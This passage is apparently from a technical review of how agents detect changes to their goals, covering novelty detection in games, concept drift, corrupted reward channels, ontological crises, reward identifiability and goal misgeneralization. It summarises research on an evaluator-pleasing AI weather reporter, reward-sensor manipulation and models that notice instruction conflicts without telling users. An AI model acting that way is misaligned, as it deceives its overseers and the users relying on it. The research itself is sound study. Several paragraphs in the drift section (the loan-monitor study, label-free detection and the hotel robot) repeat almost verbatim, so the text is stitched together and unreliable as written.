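The agent model detects such changes with a neural network trained on 1,000 simulated games without novelty. The network receives a map of the room and an estimate of what the actor is carrying, and estimates the probability of each next action. If the actor does something whose probability is below a threshold, the agent reports an unlikely action. For example, the normal rival is very unlikely to mine diamonds early in the game, so the agent reports it if it does.

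With the agent model, the agent correctly detected 95.6% of goal changes, which is consistent with 86 of 90 trials. In the other 4.4% of trials, it raised a false alarm before the change, so it missed no changes. The full version correctly detected 98.9% and also missed none.

But an unlikely action shows that behaviour has changed, which is less than showing that a goal has. To infer the goal, an observer needs to know how likely each action would be under different goals. Let $\pi(a \mid s, g)$ be the probability that an actor with goal $g$ takes action $a$ in state $s$. After $n$ actions, the odds between two goals are

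$$\frac{P(g_1 \mid a_1,\dots,a_n)}{P(g_2 \mid a_1,\dots,a_n)} = \frac{P(g_1)}{P(g_2)} \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\pi(a_i \mid s_i, g_1)}{\pi(a_i \mid s_i, g_2)}.$$

Suppose a rival that wants diamonds above all goes to the ore first in 80% of games, while an ordinary rival does so in 5%. Each game in which the rival goes to the ore first multiplies the odds that it has the diamond goal by 16. An observer who initially gave that goal a 1% chance would give it 72% after two such games and 98% after three.

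If both goals lead to the same actions, every factor in the product is 1 and the odds don't change. For example, our warehouse robot is watching a second robot, which might want either blue crates or whatever stands in aisle 4. As long as aisle 4 holds all the blue crates and nothing else, both goals lead to the same trips, and even a hundred shifts of observation don't change the odds. A single blue crate in aisle 2 could show which goal the second robot has. The observer therefore has to wait for a situation in which the goals lead to different actions, or create one.

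In one variant of the game Polycraft, the rival gained the ability to trade and began to behave just like the game's traders. The agent model quickly flagged the rival's actions and could also classify it as a trader by checking which known type of actor best predicted each move. The agent model never detected the change in another variant, where the rival behaved normally most of the time and traded only if the agent approached it.

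Even a clear change in behaviour may have a cause other than a new goal. The rival that rushes for diamonds may still want a pogo stick but expect diamonds to run out. Goel and colleagues describe the rival as changing its *strategy*, although the test counts as a goal novelty. At the start of the next game, their agent copied the unusual action and mined some diamond itself, which was a good move whether or not the rival's goal had changed.

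The agent hardly needed to detect the change either. Across the goal novelties, even the rules-only version scored 99% of what an ordinary planning agent had scored before the change. In the diamond case it did well by luck, because its planner already put diamond first.

Goel and colleagues used their model only on the other actors in the game, but the method is not limited to other agents. The warehouse robot could run a similar model over its own delivery log and flag the first red crates after the overnight retraining, provided the retraining had not also altered the model.

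### What the experiments hold fixed

Balloch and colleagues state that the agent's mission, and therefore its reward function, is "consistent throughout" the WorldCloner experiments. In their paper on NovGrid, the testbed that WorldCloner uses, they justify the same restriction by saying that changes of goal are closely related to continual and multitask learning, in which agents face a series of different tasks.

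The other testbeds also leave the agent's goal unchanged. The Polycraft agent has to make a pogo stick in every game of every trial. *NovelGym* (Goel, Wei and colleagues, 2024) sets the same task in a grid world and lists what a designer may change: the layout, the objects and actors, the crafting recipes, the available actions, the dynamics, and the cost of each action. A new cost can change which plan is best, but the list does not include the agent's goal. Zollicoffer and colleagues define novelty as a change in what the agent observes or in how states follow one another, which leaves out the reward. Their disabled goal square is the closest case to a changed task, but the agent could only find that a familiar square had stopped working, since there was no new task to discover.

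The framework of Muhammad and colleagues is broader in principle, because it includes a set of goal states in the description of the environment and allows that set to change. But its detection rule compares the predicted state with the observed one, so it can miss a change to the set of goal states that affects neither.

Suppose that, from the twentieth game onwards, the Polycraft experimenters wanted a tree tap instead of a pogo stick and told the agent nothing. As in the Cart-Pole game with a new scoring rule, the agent's predictions would still come true, and the only sign of the new task would be the score. These detectors do not use it. WorldCloner's rules predict changes in the state of the grid and contain no rewards. DreamerV2 does predict rewards, but none of the terms in Zollicoffer and colleagues' inequality depends on the reward the agent actually receives. If a new scoring rule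 left the images and movements alone, both sides of the inequality would stay the same. (An exception would be a game that displays the score on the screen.)

Zollicoffer and colleagues left reward out on purpose, because rewards may be rare and, in a dangerous setting, may fall only when it is too late to recover. That is a good reason when the danger comes from a changed world, but when the task changes, reward may be the only evidence the agent receives.

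The experiments indicate that agents with a fixed task in small simulated worlds can often detect changes in dynamics and in the behaviour of others, sometimes immediately and with few false alarms. The 95.6% detection rate for "goals" is also evidence of detecting changes in others, because the goals were the rival's. To test whether an agent notices a change in its own task, experimenters would have to change the task while keeping the dynamics and the other actors the same, and give the agent some evidence of the change, such as a new instruction or a different pattern of rewards.

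## Changes in instructions, rewards and the meaning of terms

An agent's ability to notice a new task depends on whether the change could reach it through an explicit message, through a reward or correction, or not at all. All three cases could arise for the warehouse robot, which is instructed to bring blue crates to the dock.

Suppose the dispatcher sends a message at noon telling the robot to bring red crates from now on. SAIL-ON's notes left this kind of goal change in scope. The robot can detect the change without statistics, by reading the message and recognising that it replaces the old instruction. It then only has to act on the new one.

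Suppose the managers change how many points each crate earns and tell nobody. The scanner used to add a point for each blue crate, and now it adds a point for each red one and nothing for blue. The robot's next blue crate earns nothing, and if the scanner never fails, that one delivery reveals the change. But if blue crates still earn 1 point while red ones now earn 5, the robot's score keeps rising exactly as before. The robot only learns how many points a crate earns by delivering it, so it would have to try a red crate now and then to discover that red earns more.

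Finally, suppose the warehouse packers swap the meaning of two crate colours without announcing it. Blue crates, which used to hold export orders, now hold customer returns, and green crates hold the export orders. The crates look the same and stand in the same aisles, the task file still specifies "blue", and the scanner still gives a reward for blue crates. The managers still want the export orders on the evening truck, but that now means loading green crates. The robot receives no sign of the change until somebody reacts to a truck full of returns.

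### New inputs and new answers

The swapped colours are an instance of *concept drift*, which *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (Khan and Sadaoui, 2026) defines as any change in the joint distribution $P(x,y)$ of a model's inputs and the correct answers. For the robot, $x$ is what its camera records of a crate, and $y$ is whether that crate belongs at the dock. *Virtual drift* is a change in the inputs, $P(x)$, such as the arrival of crates with a new shape. *Real drift* is a change in $P(y \mid x)$, the correct answer for the same input. The packers' swap is real drift because it changes whether a crate of a given colour belongs at the dock.

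No detector that reads only the inputs can find a change that affects only the answers. Suppose the correct answers change from $P_0(y\mid x)$ to $P_1(y \mid x)$ while $P(x)$ stays the same. Summing over the answers gives

$$\sum_y P(x)\,P_0(y\mid x) = P(x) = \sum_y P(x)\,P_1(y\mid x),$$

so the inputs have the same distribution in both cases, and any alarm based on them goes off equally often. The proof does assume that the answers have no influence on later inputs. In the warehouse they may have some, for instance if an annoyed driver carries the returns back past the robot's camera.

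The limit also applies to anything the agent calculates from its inputs, including its own confidence. *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (2026), a paper on models that rank shares, proves that monitors using only a model's predictions of its own errors do no better than chance when the correct answers change but the inputs do not. The robot is still correct that the crate in front of it is blue, and its confidence is unchanged.

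*Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) tested the limit on 1.37 million loans made over 11 years. Four monitors tracked a credit model's inputs, its scores, its confidence and the entropy (spread) of its predictions. When Solozobov altered the inputs, an index of how far they had shifted rose by up to 1.84, where a common rule of thumb treats a value of 0.2 as drift. When only the record of who repaid changed, all four monitors showed exactly zero change in every period. This was inevitable because none of them uses that record, and Solozobov presents the result as a check on the structure of the problem. In practice, such a change can go undetected until the true outcomes arrive, which takes 30 to 180 days in fraud detection and 12 to 36 months in consumer credit.

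*Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) notes that when inputs and answers change together, the inputs can reveal the change. For example, if returns are heavier than export orders, the blue crates might start to sag. But the robot could not tell from the sagging alone whether the crates' destination had changed too. Many changes in the inputs make no difference to the answers. Solozobov cites a study of supply-chain models in which every statistical test detected a highly significant shift, but none of the shifts mattered in practice.

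An agent can also ask people for the answers. Liu, Mazumder and colleagues (2022), in *AI Autonomy*, describe a hotel robot that asks each unfamiliar guest for a name and then learns the face. Because the robot asks only when a face is unfamiliar, it would keep using a known guest's old name if the guest changed it. Liu and colleagues explicitly leave concept drift aside.

Solozobov (2026), in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, tested this limit on 1.37 million loans made over 11 years. Four monitors tracked a credit model's inputs, its scores, its confidence and the entropy (spread) of its predictions. When Solozobov altered the inputs, an index of how far they had shifted rose by up to 1.84, where a common rule of thumb treats a value of 0.2 as drift. When only the loan outcomes changed, all four monitors moved by exactly zero in every period.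 This was inevitable because none of them uses the outcomes, and Solozobov presents the result as a check on the structure of the problem. In practice, such a change can stay hidden until the true outcomes arrive, which takes 30 to 180 days in fraud detection and 12 to 36 months in consumer credit.

*Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) notes that if inputs and answers change together, the change can be detected from the inputs. For example, the blue crates might start to sag if they held returns instead of export orders and returns were heavier. The robot could detect the sagging, but it could not tell from this whether the crates' destination had changed too, and many changes in the inputs make no difference to the answers. Solozobov cites a study of supply-chain models in which every statistical test reported a highly significant shift, but none of the shifts mattered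 in practice.

An agent can also ask people for the answers. *AI Autonomy* (Liu, Mazumder and colleagues, 2022) describes a hotel robot that asks each unfamiliar guest for a name and then learns the face. Because the robot asks only when it sees an unfamiliar face, it would keep using a known guest's old name if the guest changed it. The paper explicitly excludes concept drift.

### Detecting the change from corrections

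*One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023) relates real drift to statistical independence. If there is no real drift, a crate's arrival date gives no further information about where it belongs once you know what it looks like. To test this, the robot needs the correct destinations of some crates as well as their arrival dates.

Suppose the dock workers press "right" or "wrong" after each delivery, and press "wrong" by mistake for 5% of correct ones. If nothing has changed and the mistakes are independent, the chance that the next three deliveries all draw a "wrong" is

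$$0.05^3 = 0.000125,$$

or 1 in 8,000. If the packers have swapped the crates and the workers now reject 95% of the blue ones, the chance is $0.95^3$, or about 86%. Three contradictions in a row are therefore nearly 6,900 times as likely after the swap as before it. Even a robot that had given the swap only a 1 in 1,000 chance beforehand should now put it at 87%.

A robot that sounds the alarm after every run of three contradictions would raise a false alarm about once in 8,400 corrections and would need 3.3 corrections on average to notice a swap. How many crates it delivers before then depends on how often the workers check. If they judge only one crate in 50, the robot will deliver about 170 crates of returns before it notices.

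Established detectors work on the same principle. Khan and Sadaoui describe one called EDDM, which tracks the gaps between a model's successive errors. It adds the average gap to twice the standard deviation, issues a warning when this sum falls below 95% of its highest value so far, and declares drift below 90%. The method suits gradual changes but is sensitive to noise and prone to false alarms.

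An error rate is also an imperfect guide to whether the right answers have changed. *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* cites a result that no detector based only on a model's losses works in all cases. Suppose 5% of blue crates are scratched and belong in the repair shop, but the robot takes them to the dock. If the managers then decide that scratched crates may go to the dock but dented ones (another 5%) may not, the robot makes as many errors as before, even though the right answer has changed for a tenth of its blue crates. A detector that only counted complaints would miss this change, but one that recorded which crates drew them could find it.

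### When the feedback itself is wrong

The figure of 1 in 8,000 depends on the mistakes being independent, which they won't be if all the corrections come from one faulty terminal. If each terminal has a 1 in 1,000 chance of having a stuck "wrong" button, and the task hasn't changed, the chance of three contradictions in a row from a single terminal is about 1 in 890. The chance of getting them from three separate terminals is still about 1 in 7,600.

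Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, analyse what an agent can learn from a reward signal that may be systematically wrong. One of their examples is a household robot whose reward sensor shorts out in the shower and then gives the maximum reading. Each state $s$ has a true reward $\dot R(s)$ between 0 and 1, corresponding to what the designers want, and a corruption function $C_s$ that turns it into the reward the agent observes:

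$$\hat R(s) = C_s\big(\dot R(s)\big).$$

Their no-free-lunch theorem concerns a class $\mathcal M$ of possible worlds. Let the possible rewards be evenly spaced values from 0 to 1, and let the class contain every true reward function and every corruption function. Then for every policy $\pi$, starting state $s_0$ and time $t$,

$$\mathrm{Reg}(\mathcal M,\pi,s_0,t) \;\ge\; \tfrac12 \max_{\check\pi}\, \mathrm{Reg}(\mathcal M,\check\pi,s_0,t),$$

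where $\mathrm{Reg}$ is the regret, measured in true reward, in whichever world of the class is worst for the policy. The cleverest possible agent can at best halve the worst-case regret of the most foolish one.

The proof pairs each world with another in which the true reward of every state is $1-\dot R(s)$ and the corruption function differs so that the agent observes the same rewards. Any policy therefore behaves the same way in both, and its true rewards in the two worlds add up to $t$. The shower robot cannot tell whether the shower's reward is false and the reward for baking cakes is genuine, or the reverse.

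Everitt and colleagues treat the true reward as fixed, but the same pairing also applies when the true reward changes over time. If the managers' wishes flipped one night and the scanner's errors flipped with them, the robot's observations would continue as before, so it could not detect either flip.

The theorem allows any corruption, so Everitt and colleagues next restrict it. They assume that certain *safe* states are never corrupt and that at most $q$ of the remaining, risky states are. They also make the environment easy by letting the agent get from any state to any other and stay there, and by making high true rewards common. Even with these restrictions, there are classes of worlds in which an agent that maximises observed reward loses, in the long run, an average of $1 - 1/n$ per step, where $n$ is the number of risky states. With 100 such states, that is 0.99 out of a possible 1.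 For almost any prior beliefs, the same is true of a more sophisticated agent that treats the observed reward only as evidence about the true one. After exploring, this agent settles on the state it believes is best, but the class includes a world with identical observations in which that state is the worst.

The agent does better if it can learn about a state's reward while in a different state, which Everitt and colleagues call *decoupled* feedback. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns the shower's reward only in the shower, where the sensor is faulty. With decoupled feedback, it could ask someone in the kitchen. Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent can learn the whole true reward function in a finite expected time if it can observe each state's reward either from a safe state or from more than $2q$ states. With more than $2q$ observations, a majority vote must give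 the right answer. If at most two terminals in the warehouse are corrupt ($q = 2$), five are enough, because at least three report correctly.

This assumes that the errors come from the place where the agent receives its feedback. A vote doesn't help if a mistaken memo has misled all the workers in the same way. It also settles the true reward permanently, whereas an agent watching for a change would have to keep polling and discard old votes.

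Randomness can limit the damage without any richer data. A *quantilising* agent chooses at random among all the states whose observed reward reaches a threshold, instead of going to the highest. In the easy environments, with the best threshold, Everitt and colleagues bound its average loss per step by

$$1-\Big(1-\sqrt{q/|\mathcal S|}\Big)^2,$$

where $|\mathcal S|$ is the number of states. If at most 0.1% of the states are corrupt, the loss is at most about 0.06. Such an agent never finds out which rewards are false. It does well because it is unlikely to pick one of them.

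### When the agent's concepts change

So far the robot's description of the warehouse has stayed the same. But an agent that learns may replace its world model with a better one, and its goal may contain terms from the old model. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) gives the example of an agent whose task is to keep a region at a certain temperature, where temperature depends on the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts quantum physics, its new model may contain no clearly defined atoms, and the goal no longer determines which states are good. Similarly, the warehouse robot's old map might show the dock as a single place, while a more accurate map shows a north bay and a south bay and has no entry called "dock", the word used in the robot's instruction.

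In this example, neither the warehouse nor the managers' wishes have changed. A designer could avoid the problem by defining the goal over the agent's sensory inputs, such as a reward signal, because those stay the same when the model changes. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because designers care about the outside world, and the signal is only a proxy that the agent may manipulate.

de Blanc proposes translating the goal instead. Let $O_0$ be the set of states in the old model, $O_1$ the set in the new one, and $U$ the utility function that gives each old state a value. The translation is a map $\phi$ that assigns to each new state a probability distribution over old states. The value of a new state is then the average value of the old states it corresponds to, written $U \circ \phi$.

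To choose $\phi$, de Blanc also introduces a map in the other direction, called $\phi^{-1}$ although it need not be a true inverse. Each model should be able to stand in for the other. If you translate a new state into the old model, predict the effect of an action there and translate the result back, you should get what the new model predicts directly. Let $T^a$ be a model's table of transition probabilities for action $a$, and $A$ its table of what the agent observes in each state. The maps should make the following total of Kullback–Leibler divergences as small as possible:

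$$\sum_a \Big[ D(T_1^a \,\|\, \phi^{-1}T_0^a\phi) + D(T_0^a \,\|\, \phi T_1^a \phi^{-1}) \Big] + D(A_1 \,\|\, A_0\phi) + D(A_0 \,\|\, A_1\phi^{-1}).$$

(The last two terms follow de Blanc's description in words. The printed formula has extra factors there that make the tables' sizes incompatible.)

de Blanc tests the idea on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between. It then discovers that the corridor has five positions. The best translation found in ten runs matches the ends with the ends, and assigns the new middle position to the old second and third positions with a probability of about one half each. The agent still wants to be at the right-hand end, as one would hope.

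The result is less neat for other goals. If the agent had wanted to stand in the third of the four positions, the same map would give the new fourth position a value of 1 and the new third position a value of about 0.5. The agent would then value two positions instead of one, purely because of which positions resemble each other in the two models.

de Blanc calls the method ad hoc. It covers only models with finitely many states, it is not tractable for large ones, and it assumes that the agent's sensors and motors stay the same. The search also found several local optima, so another search might settle on a different translation. A deeper weakness is that the criterion considers only how well the models predict each other. If crates behave identically in the two bays but the truck stops at only one, the method has no reason to prefer that one.

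Some concepts are safer to build a goal on than others. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) consider two models that make the same predictions about certain observations but explain them with different hidden variables. They find that, roughly, a variable in one model is guaranteed to be a function of the variables in the other if and only if any single observation is enough to determine it and the observations are independent of each other once its value is known. Temperature in a gas at equilibrium is an example, because every part of the gas has the same temperature and the parts otherwise vary independently. A crate's colour meets at least the first condition, since a photograph of any side shows it, but whether the crate holds an export order does not if the only evidence is a slip of paper inside.

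### Noticing that a term no longer fits

In the podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (AXRP, 2022), Armstrong places such cases on a continuum. It runs from a car painted a new colour, which is obviously still a car, to extreme changes of ontology, where it is unclear what the old concept should now mean.

An agent can easily notice the problem if its old term stops producing an answer. If the robot looks up "dock" on the new map and finds no entry, it can report the failure and ask. If its software picks the closest match instead, the robot may take "dock" to mean the north bay and continue without reporting a problem. de Blanc's procedure has the same drawback, because it always finds a best available translation, however bad. The total left over after the search could serve as a warning, since it is zero for two identical models and grows as the fit gets worse,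 but it would also grow with differences unrelated to the goal.

The agent can check more directly by keeping the old model for a while and applying both models to stored cases. Suppose the robot's log holds 1,000 deliveries that counted as "at the dock" on the old map, and the new software counts only 600 of them. The robot then knows that the term's meaning has shifted and which deliveries to ask about. This check would not reveal the packers' swap, though, because it compares two of the agent's own readings, and both models would classify the crates as blue.

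### Do language models notice a changed task?

Language-model agents receive most of their goals as text, so researchers can directly test how they respond to changed instructions. In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) gave six models 165 web tasks, such as shopping or editing a code repository. About 60% of the way through each task, a simulated user sent a message that added a requirement, corrected a mistake or withdrew a detail. The researchers also ran the same tasks without the message and judged both runs by the final request.

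When the message added a requirement, Claude Opus 4.5 completed 91 of the 165 tasks, compared with 22 when nobody sent it. The weakest model, Mistral Large 3, completed 36 compared with 14. When the message corrected a mistake, most models almost never succeeded without it, while Opus succeeded in more than half of the tasks with it. Most of the gains came within about ten actions of the message. These models plainly registered an explicit change, and their remaining failures may partly reflect how hard the web tasks were. (Newer models have since replaced several of them.)

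A model can notice a problem without reporting it. *ConInstruct* (2025) tests models on instructions whose requirements conflict. Proprietary models were good at detecting the conflicts when tested on this, but they often did not mention them to the user and produced answers that met only some of the requirements.

A change is harder to notice when nobody announces it. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) presents 400 scenarios in which a later remark makes an earlier one out of date without contradicting it. For example, a user says that they cycle to work every day, and months later mentions a broken leg. In half of the scenarios, both remarks concern the same attribute, such as the user's home city. In the rest, as with the broken leg, the agent has to infer that a change in one thing affects another. The remarks appear in conversation histories of up to 150,000 tokens (word fragments).

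Chao and colleagues asked three questions about each scenario. The first was whether the old belief still held. The second assumed the old belief was true, for example by requesting a maintenance plan for the bicycle the user rides every day. The third requested a commuting plan without mentioning either remark. Each cell below gives the success rate for changes to the same attribute, then for changes that the agent has to infer from another attribute.

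| System | Asked directly | False premise | No hint | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.0% / 69.0% | 30.0% / 14.0% | 71.0% / 55.0% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.0% / 42.0% | 4.0% / 3.5% | 39.0% / 23.0% | 31.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 35.0% / 9.0% | 2.0% / 2.0% | 29.0% / 17.0% | 15.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 30.0% / 9.5% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 11.0% / 1.5% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini with LightMem | 52.5% / 21.5% | 1.0% / 0.5% | 23.5% / 7.5% | 17.8% |
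| GPT-4o-mini with CUPMem | 91.0% / 89.0% | 78.0% / 75.0% | 32.0% / 43.0% | 68.0% |

The false-premise results matter most for changed goals, because an outdated instruction is a premise the agent would have to question. Gemini usually identified an outdated belief when asked directly, but it mostly went along with requests that assumed the belief was true. However, the scores do not include a false-alarm rate. Every scenario contains a conflict, so a system that labelled all its memories outdated would score well when asked directly.

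The agents often had the evidence but did not use it. LightMem, a program that stores and retrieves memories for a model, retrieved the new remark for 77.5% of the direct and false-premise questions. But when the new remark first arrived and LightMem retrieved the old one with it, the program marked only 3.3% of the old entries for updating. CUPMem, the prototype by Chao and colleagues, checks whether old entries are still valid as soon as new evidence arrives. It greatly improved the handling of false premises, although Gemini remained better at applying a change when the question contained no hint.

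*PACMI* (2026) proposes recording which memories depend on which others, so that an agent can re-examine everything that depended on an outdated one. The same idea would help the warehouse robot with its swapped crates. Suppose its task file reads "bring blue crates to the dock because they hold the export orders". If the robot sees a packer put an export order into a green crate, it has a reason to question its instruction. If the file left out the explanation about export orders, what the robot saw would have no bearing on its task.

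## Goals that training could not tell apart

An agent can start doing the wrong thing even though nobody has changed its instruction, rewards or controller. This happens when several goals fitted its training equally well but require different actions under new conditions.

The problem is easiest to state for *reward learning*, in which a system infers a reward function from evidence of what people want, such as an expert's demonstrations or a person's choices between two courses of action. A reward function is a rule that assigns a number to each step or outcome. It is *identifiable* if the data single it out, but usually even unlimited data do not. For example, if an operator always takes blue crates to the dock, this doesn't show whether each crate is worth one point or two, because doubling every reward leaves the best behaviour the same.

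Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, treat a data source as a function $f$ that turns the true reward function $R^*$ into data. With enough data, a sensible learner arrives at some $R'$ for which $f(R') = f(R^*)$, but the data do not determine which one. Whatever the learner then computes from the reward function, such as the best policy, is another function $g$. The ambiguity is harmless for that use if

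$$f(R') = f(R^*) \;\Rightarrow\; g(R') = g(R^*).$$

Doubling every reward does not change which policy is best for the robot, but it matters if someone wants to weigh the rewards against the cost of electricity.

Two less obvious ambiguities recur. *Redistribution* moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the action's average reward the same. *Potential shaping* adds a reward for entering a state and a matching penalty for leaving it. For example, the robot might get 90 extra points for entering a side room and lose 100 when it leaves one step later. If the robot discounts reward by 10% per step, the two cancel.

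| Data, in unlimited supply | What they leave open |
|---|---|
| Flawless demonstrations that include every best action | Any change that keeps the same actions best |
| Demonstrations by someone who errs less often when more is at stake | Redistribution and potential shaping |
| The exact total reward of each complete episode | Shaping that cancels over the episode, and rewards for steps the agent can never reach |
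| Noisy choices between short stretches of behaviour | Only rewards for impossible steps |
| Error-free choices between the same stretches | At least the scale of the rewards, and in some environments everything except their order and which are zero |

Noisy choices are more informative than error-free ones because we can estimate from the error rate how much the options differ in value. Under a standard model of errors, someone who chooses an outcome over nothing 73% of the time values it at about 1 point. If they always chose it, we would learn only that they value it above zero. This estimate works only if people err in the way the model assumes.

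Most of these sources, though not error-free choices, are enough to find the best policy in the environment that produced the data. The ambiguity becomes a problem when the environment changes.

### When the dynamics change

Suppose the robot can put a crate on a conveyor, which carries it to the main truck with probability 0.9 and to the overflow truck with probability 0.1. It can also leave the crate in the storeroom, which is worth 0.5 points. The operators who demonstrate the task prefer the conveyor. One reward function that explains this gives 1 point for the main truck and 0 for the overflow truck. Another gives 0 and 9. The conveyor's average value is the same under both:

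$$0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 0 \;=\; 0.9 \;=\; 0.9 \times 0 + 0.1 \times 9.$$

The conveyor scores 0.4 points higher than the storeroom under either function, so even the operators' rate of mistakes would be the same. Suppose an electrician then rewires the conveyor, reversing the probabilities. The conveyor's value becomes 0.1 under the first function and 8.1 under the second. The robot should switch to the storeroom if the first function is correct and stay with the conveyor if the second is.

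Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that this can happen with any change in dynamics. Let $\tau_1(s,a)$ and $\tau_2(s,a)$ be the probabilities of the next state $S'$ in training and in deployment, after action $a$ in state $s$. Take any reward function $R_1$ and any table of target values $r(s,a)$. Then there is a reward function $R_2$ with

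$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau_1}[R_2(s,a,S')] = \mathbb{E}_{\tau_1}[R_1(s,a,S')]$$

for every state and action, and

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau_2}[R_2(s,a,S')] = r(s,a)$$

wherever $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ differ. Data that constrain only the average reward over next states, including demonstrations, cannot separate $R_1$ from $R_2$. For each action, the proof needs rewards that satisfy two linear equations, and a solution always exists because two different probability distributions are never multiples of each other. If we want the rewired conveyor to be worth $v$, the rewards for the main and overflow trucks are

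$$\frac{8.1 - v}{8} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{9(v-0.1)}{8}.$$

Setting $v = -100$ gives about 13.5 and −112.6. The demonstrations are therefore consistent with a goal under which using the rewired conveyor would be disastrous.

Two reward functions that training could not tell apart can disagree about an action when its effects change. In an example from Skalse and Abate, an agent on a slippery grid tries to step right and lands directly to the right, up and to the right, or down and to the right with equal probability. Rewards of 1 for all three squares average to 1, and so do rewards of −1 for the middle square and 2 for the other two. Once the floor is dry, the first reward function rewards stepping right and the second penalizes it. Changing how much the agent values future rewards can also expose a difference. If the robot values rewards at each step at 80% of those at the step before,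 instead of 90%, the points gained and lost by visiting the side room no longer cancel, and the detour earns a net 10 points.

The lemma covers even the smallest change in dynamics, but only because it puts no limit on the rewards. When rewards are bounded, small changes do little harm. For example, if neither truck can have a negative reward, and the chance of reaching the main truck falls from 0.9 to 0.89, the conveyor's value must lie between 0.89 and 0.99.

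The lemma also assumes that rewards may depend on the outcome. Skalse and colleagues point out that redistribution is impossible if the reward depends only on the state and the action. The conveyor would then be worth 0.9 however it was wired, but this would mean that the managers care about using the conveyor, not about where the crates go.

Other data would have separated the two goals. If the robot sees the reward for each outcome, a single crate on the main truck is enough, since it earns 1 point under the first function and none under the second. Demonstrations on a second conveyor would also help. If that conveyor sends 40% of crates to the main truck, it is worth 0.4 under the first function and 5.4 under the second, so the operators would avoid it under the first and use it under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two data sources always leaves less ambiguity than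 using either alone, unless one already contains all the information in the other. No such data can reveal the reward for an outcome that was impossible in training.

### Goal misgeneralization

Even when an agent receives its reward directly, as in reinforcement learning, training can fail to separate two goals. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, so "get the coin" and "go to the right" earned the same reward. When the experimenters moved the coin, the agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

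The game's physics stayed the same, but the agent met arrangements it had never seen in training. A follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), shows why the raw score is misleading. A standard agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, but a player that just moved and jumped to the right at random got it in 55.50%, because the coin was often in its path.

More varied training helped. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. Shah and colleagues varied its position only within the last 20% of the level, and the agent learned to find it anywhere. In other cases the right generalization is unclear. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, which was consistent with its training.

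The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still uses the coin to illustrate goal misgeneralization, but later work has clarified when it happens. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments in which a simulated mouse searches mazes for cheese that is usually in the top left corner. If the cheese is elsewhere in 1% of mazes and is worth at most 1 point, a mouse that always runs to the corner loses at most 0.01 points per maze on average. Training that gets within 0.01 of the best score may therefore never correct the habit. With standard training, the wrong goal persisted in two of three environments until it called for different behavior from the right goal in about 10% of levels, while in the third environment 1% was enough to correct it.

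Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried training in which an adversary picks the levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. In theory, this rules out the failure on every level the adversary can choose. It worked in the cheese maze when 1% of levels were informative, but failed in some settings when such levels were rarer. The method also requires the reward to be correct in those unusual levels, where designers are most likely to have made a mistake.

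An agent's choice among goals that fit its training equally well is partly predictable. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach a particular coloured shape in a maze, then gave most of them a second stage of training with a different target. They then tested the agents on 276 pairs of objects. For each agent, they used some of the pairs to give every object a score, and these scores correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often in about 90% of the other pairs. Shape usually mattered more than colour, and preferences from the first stage often persisted after the second. A simple model of the training history predicted many of these preferences. Developers can use such a model because they have the training records, but an agent usually cannot consult them.

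Researchers can build the same kind of failure into a language model. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, taught a small model to answer as one of two characters. "Alice" answered questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, while "Bob" did the reverse. The model initially played each about half the time. Rewarding correct answers to A questions raised its accuracy on them from 40% to 63% and cut its accuracy on B questions from 40% to zero, although the questions were identical apart from the label. A policy that answered everything would have earned the same reward, but the model had learned only Alice and Bob. The set-up is artificial, so it shows only that this failure is possible. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* describes a less contrived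 example, in which an agent that reliably fetched a key to open a door was also drawn to the key when there was no door.

More feedback of the same kind may never settle which goal an agent has learned. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) considers an AI weather reporter that must answer questions about sunshine, which its developers cannot observe. One possible agent reports its own best estimate, and another predicts which answer the evaluators would accept. As long as the evaluators are right, both give the same answers. The paper proves that no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour can guarantee the honest agent, even if all the feedback is correct. The theorem does not establish how likely training is to produce the other agent, and it does not rule out methods that examine an agent's internal workings. But it means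 that operators who train an agent with feedback alone cannot rely on what it says its goal is.

### What the agent can detect

In CoinRun, the agent's goal did not change when the coin moved. Its policy was the same before and after, so a detector of goal changes would have been correct to find none. "Get the coin" was only one of several descriptions of the goal that fit the agent's behavior in training, and an observer who had used it might conclude that the goal had changed.

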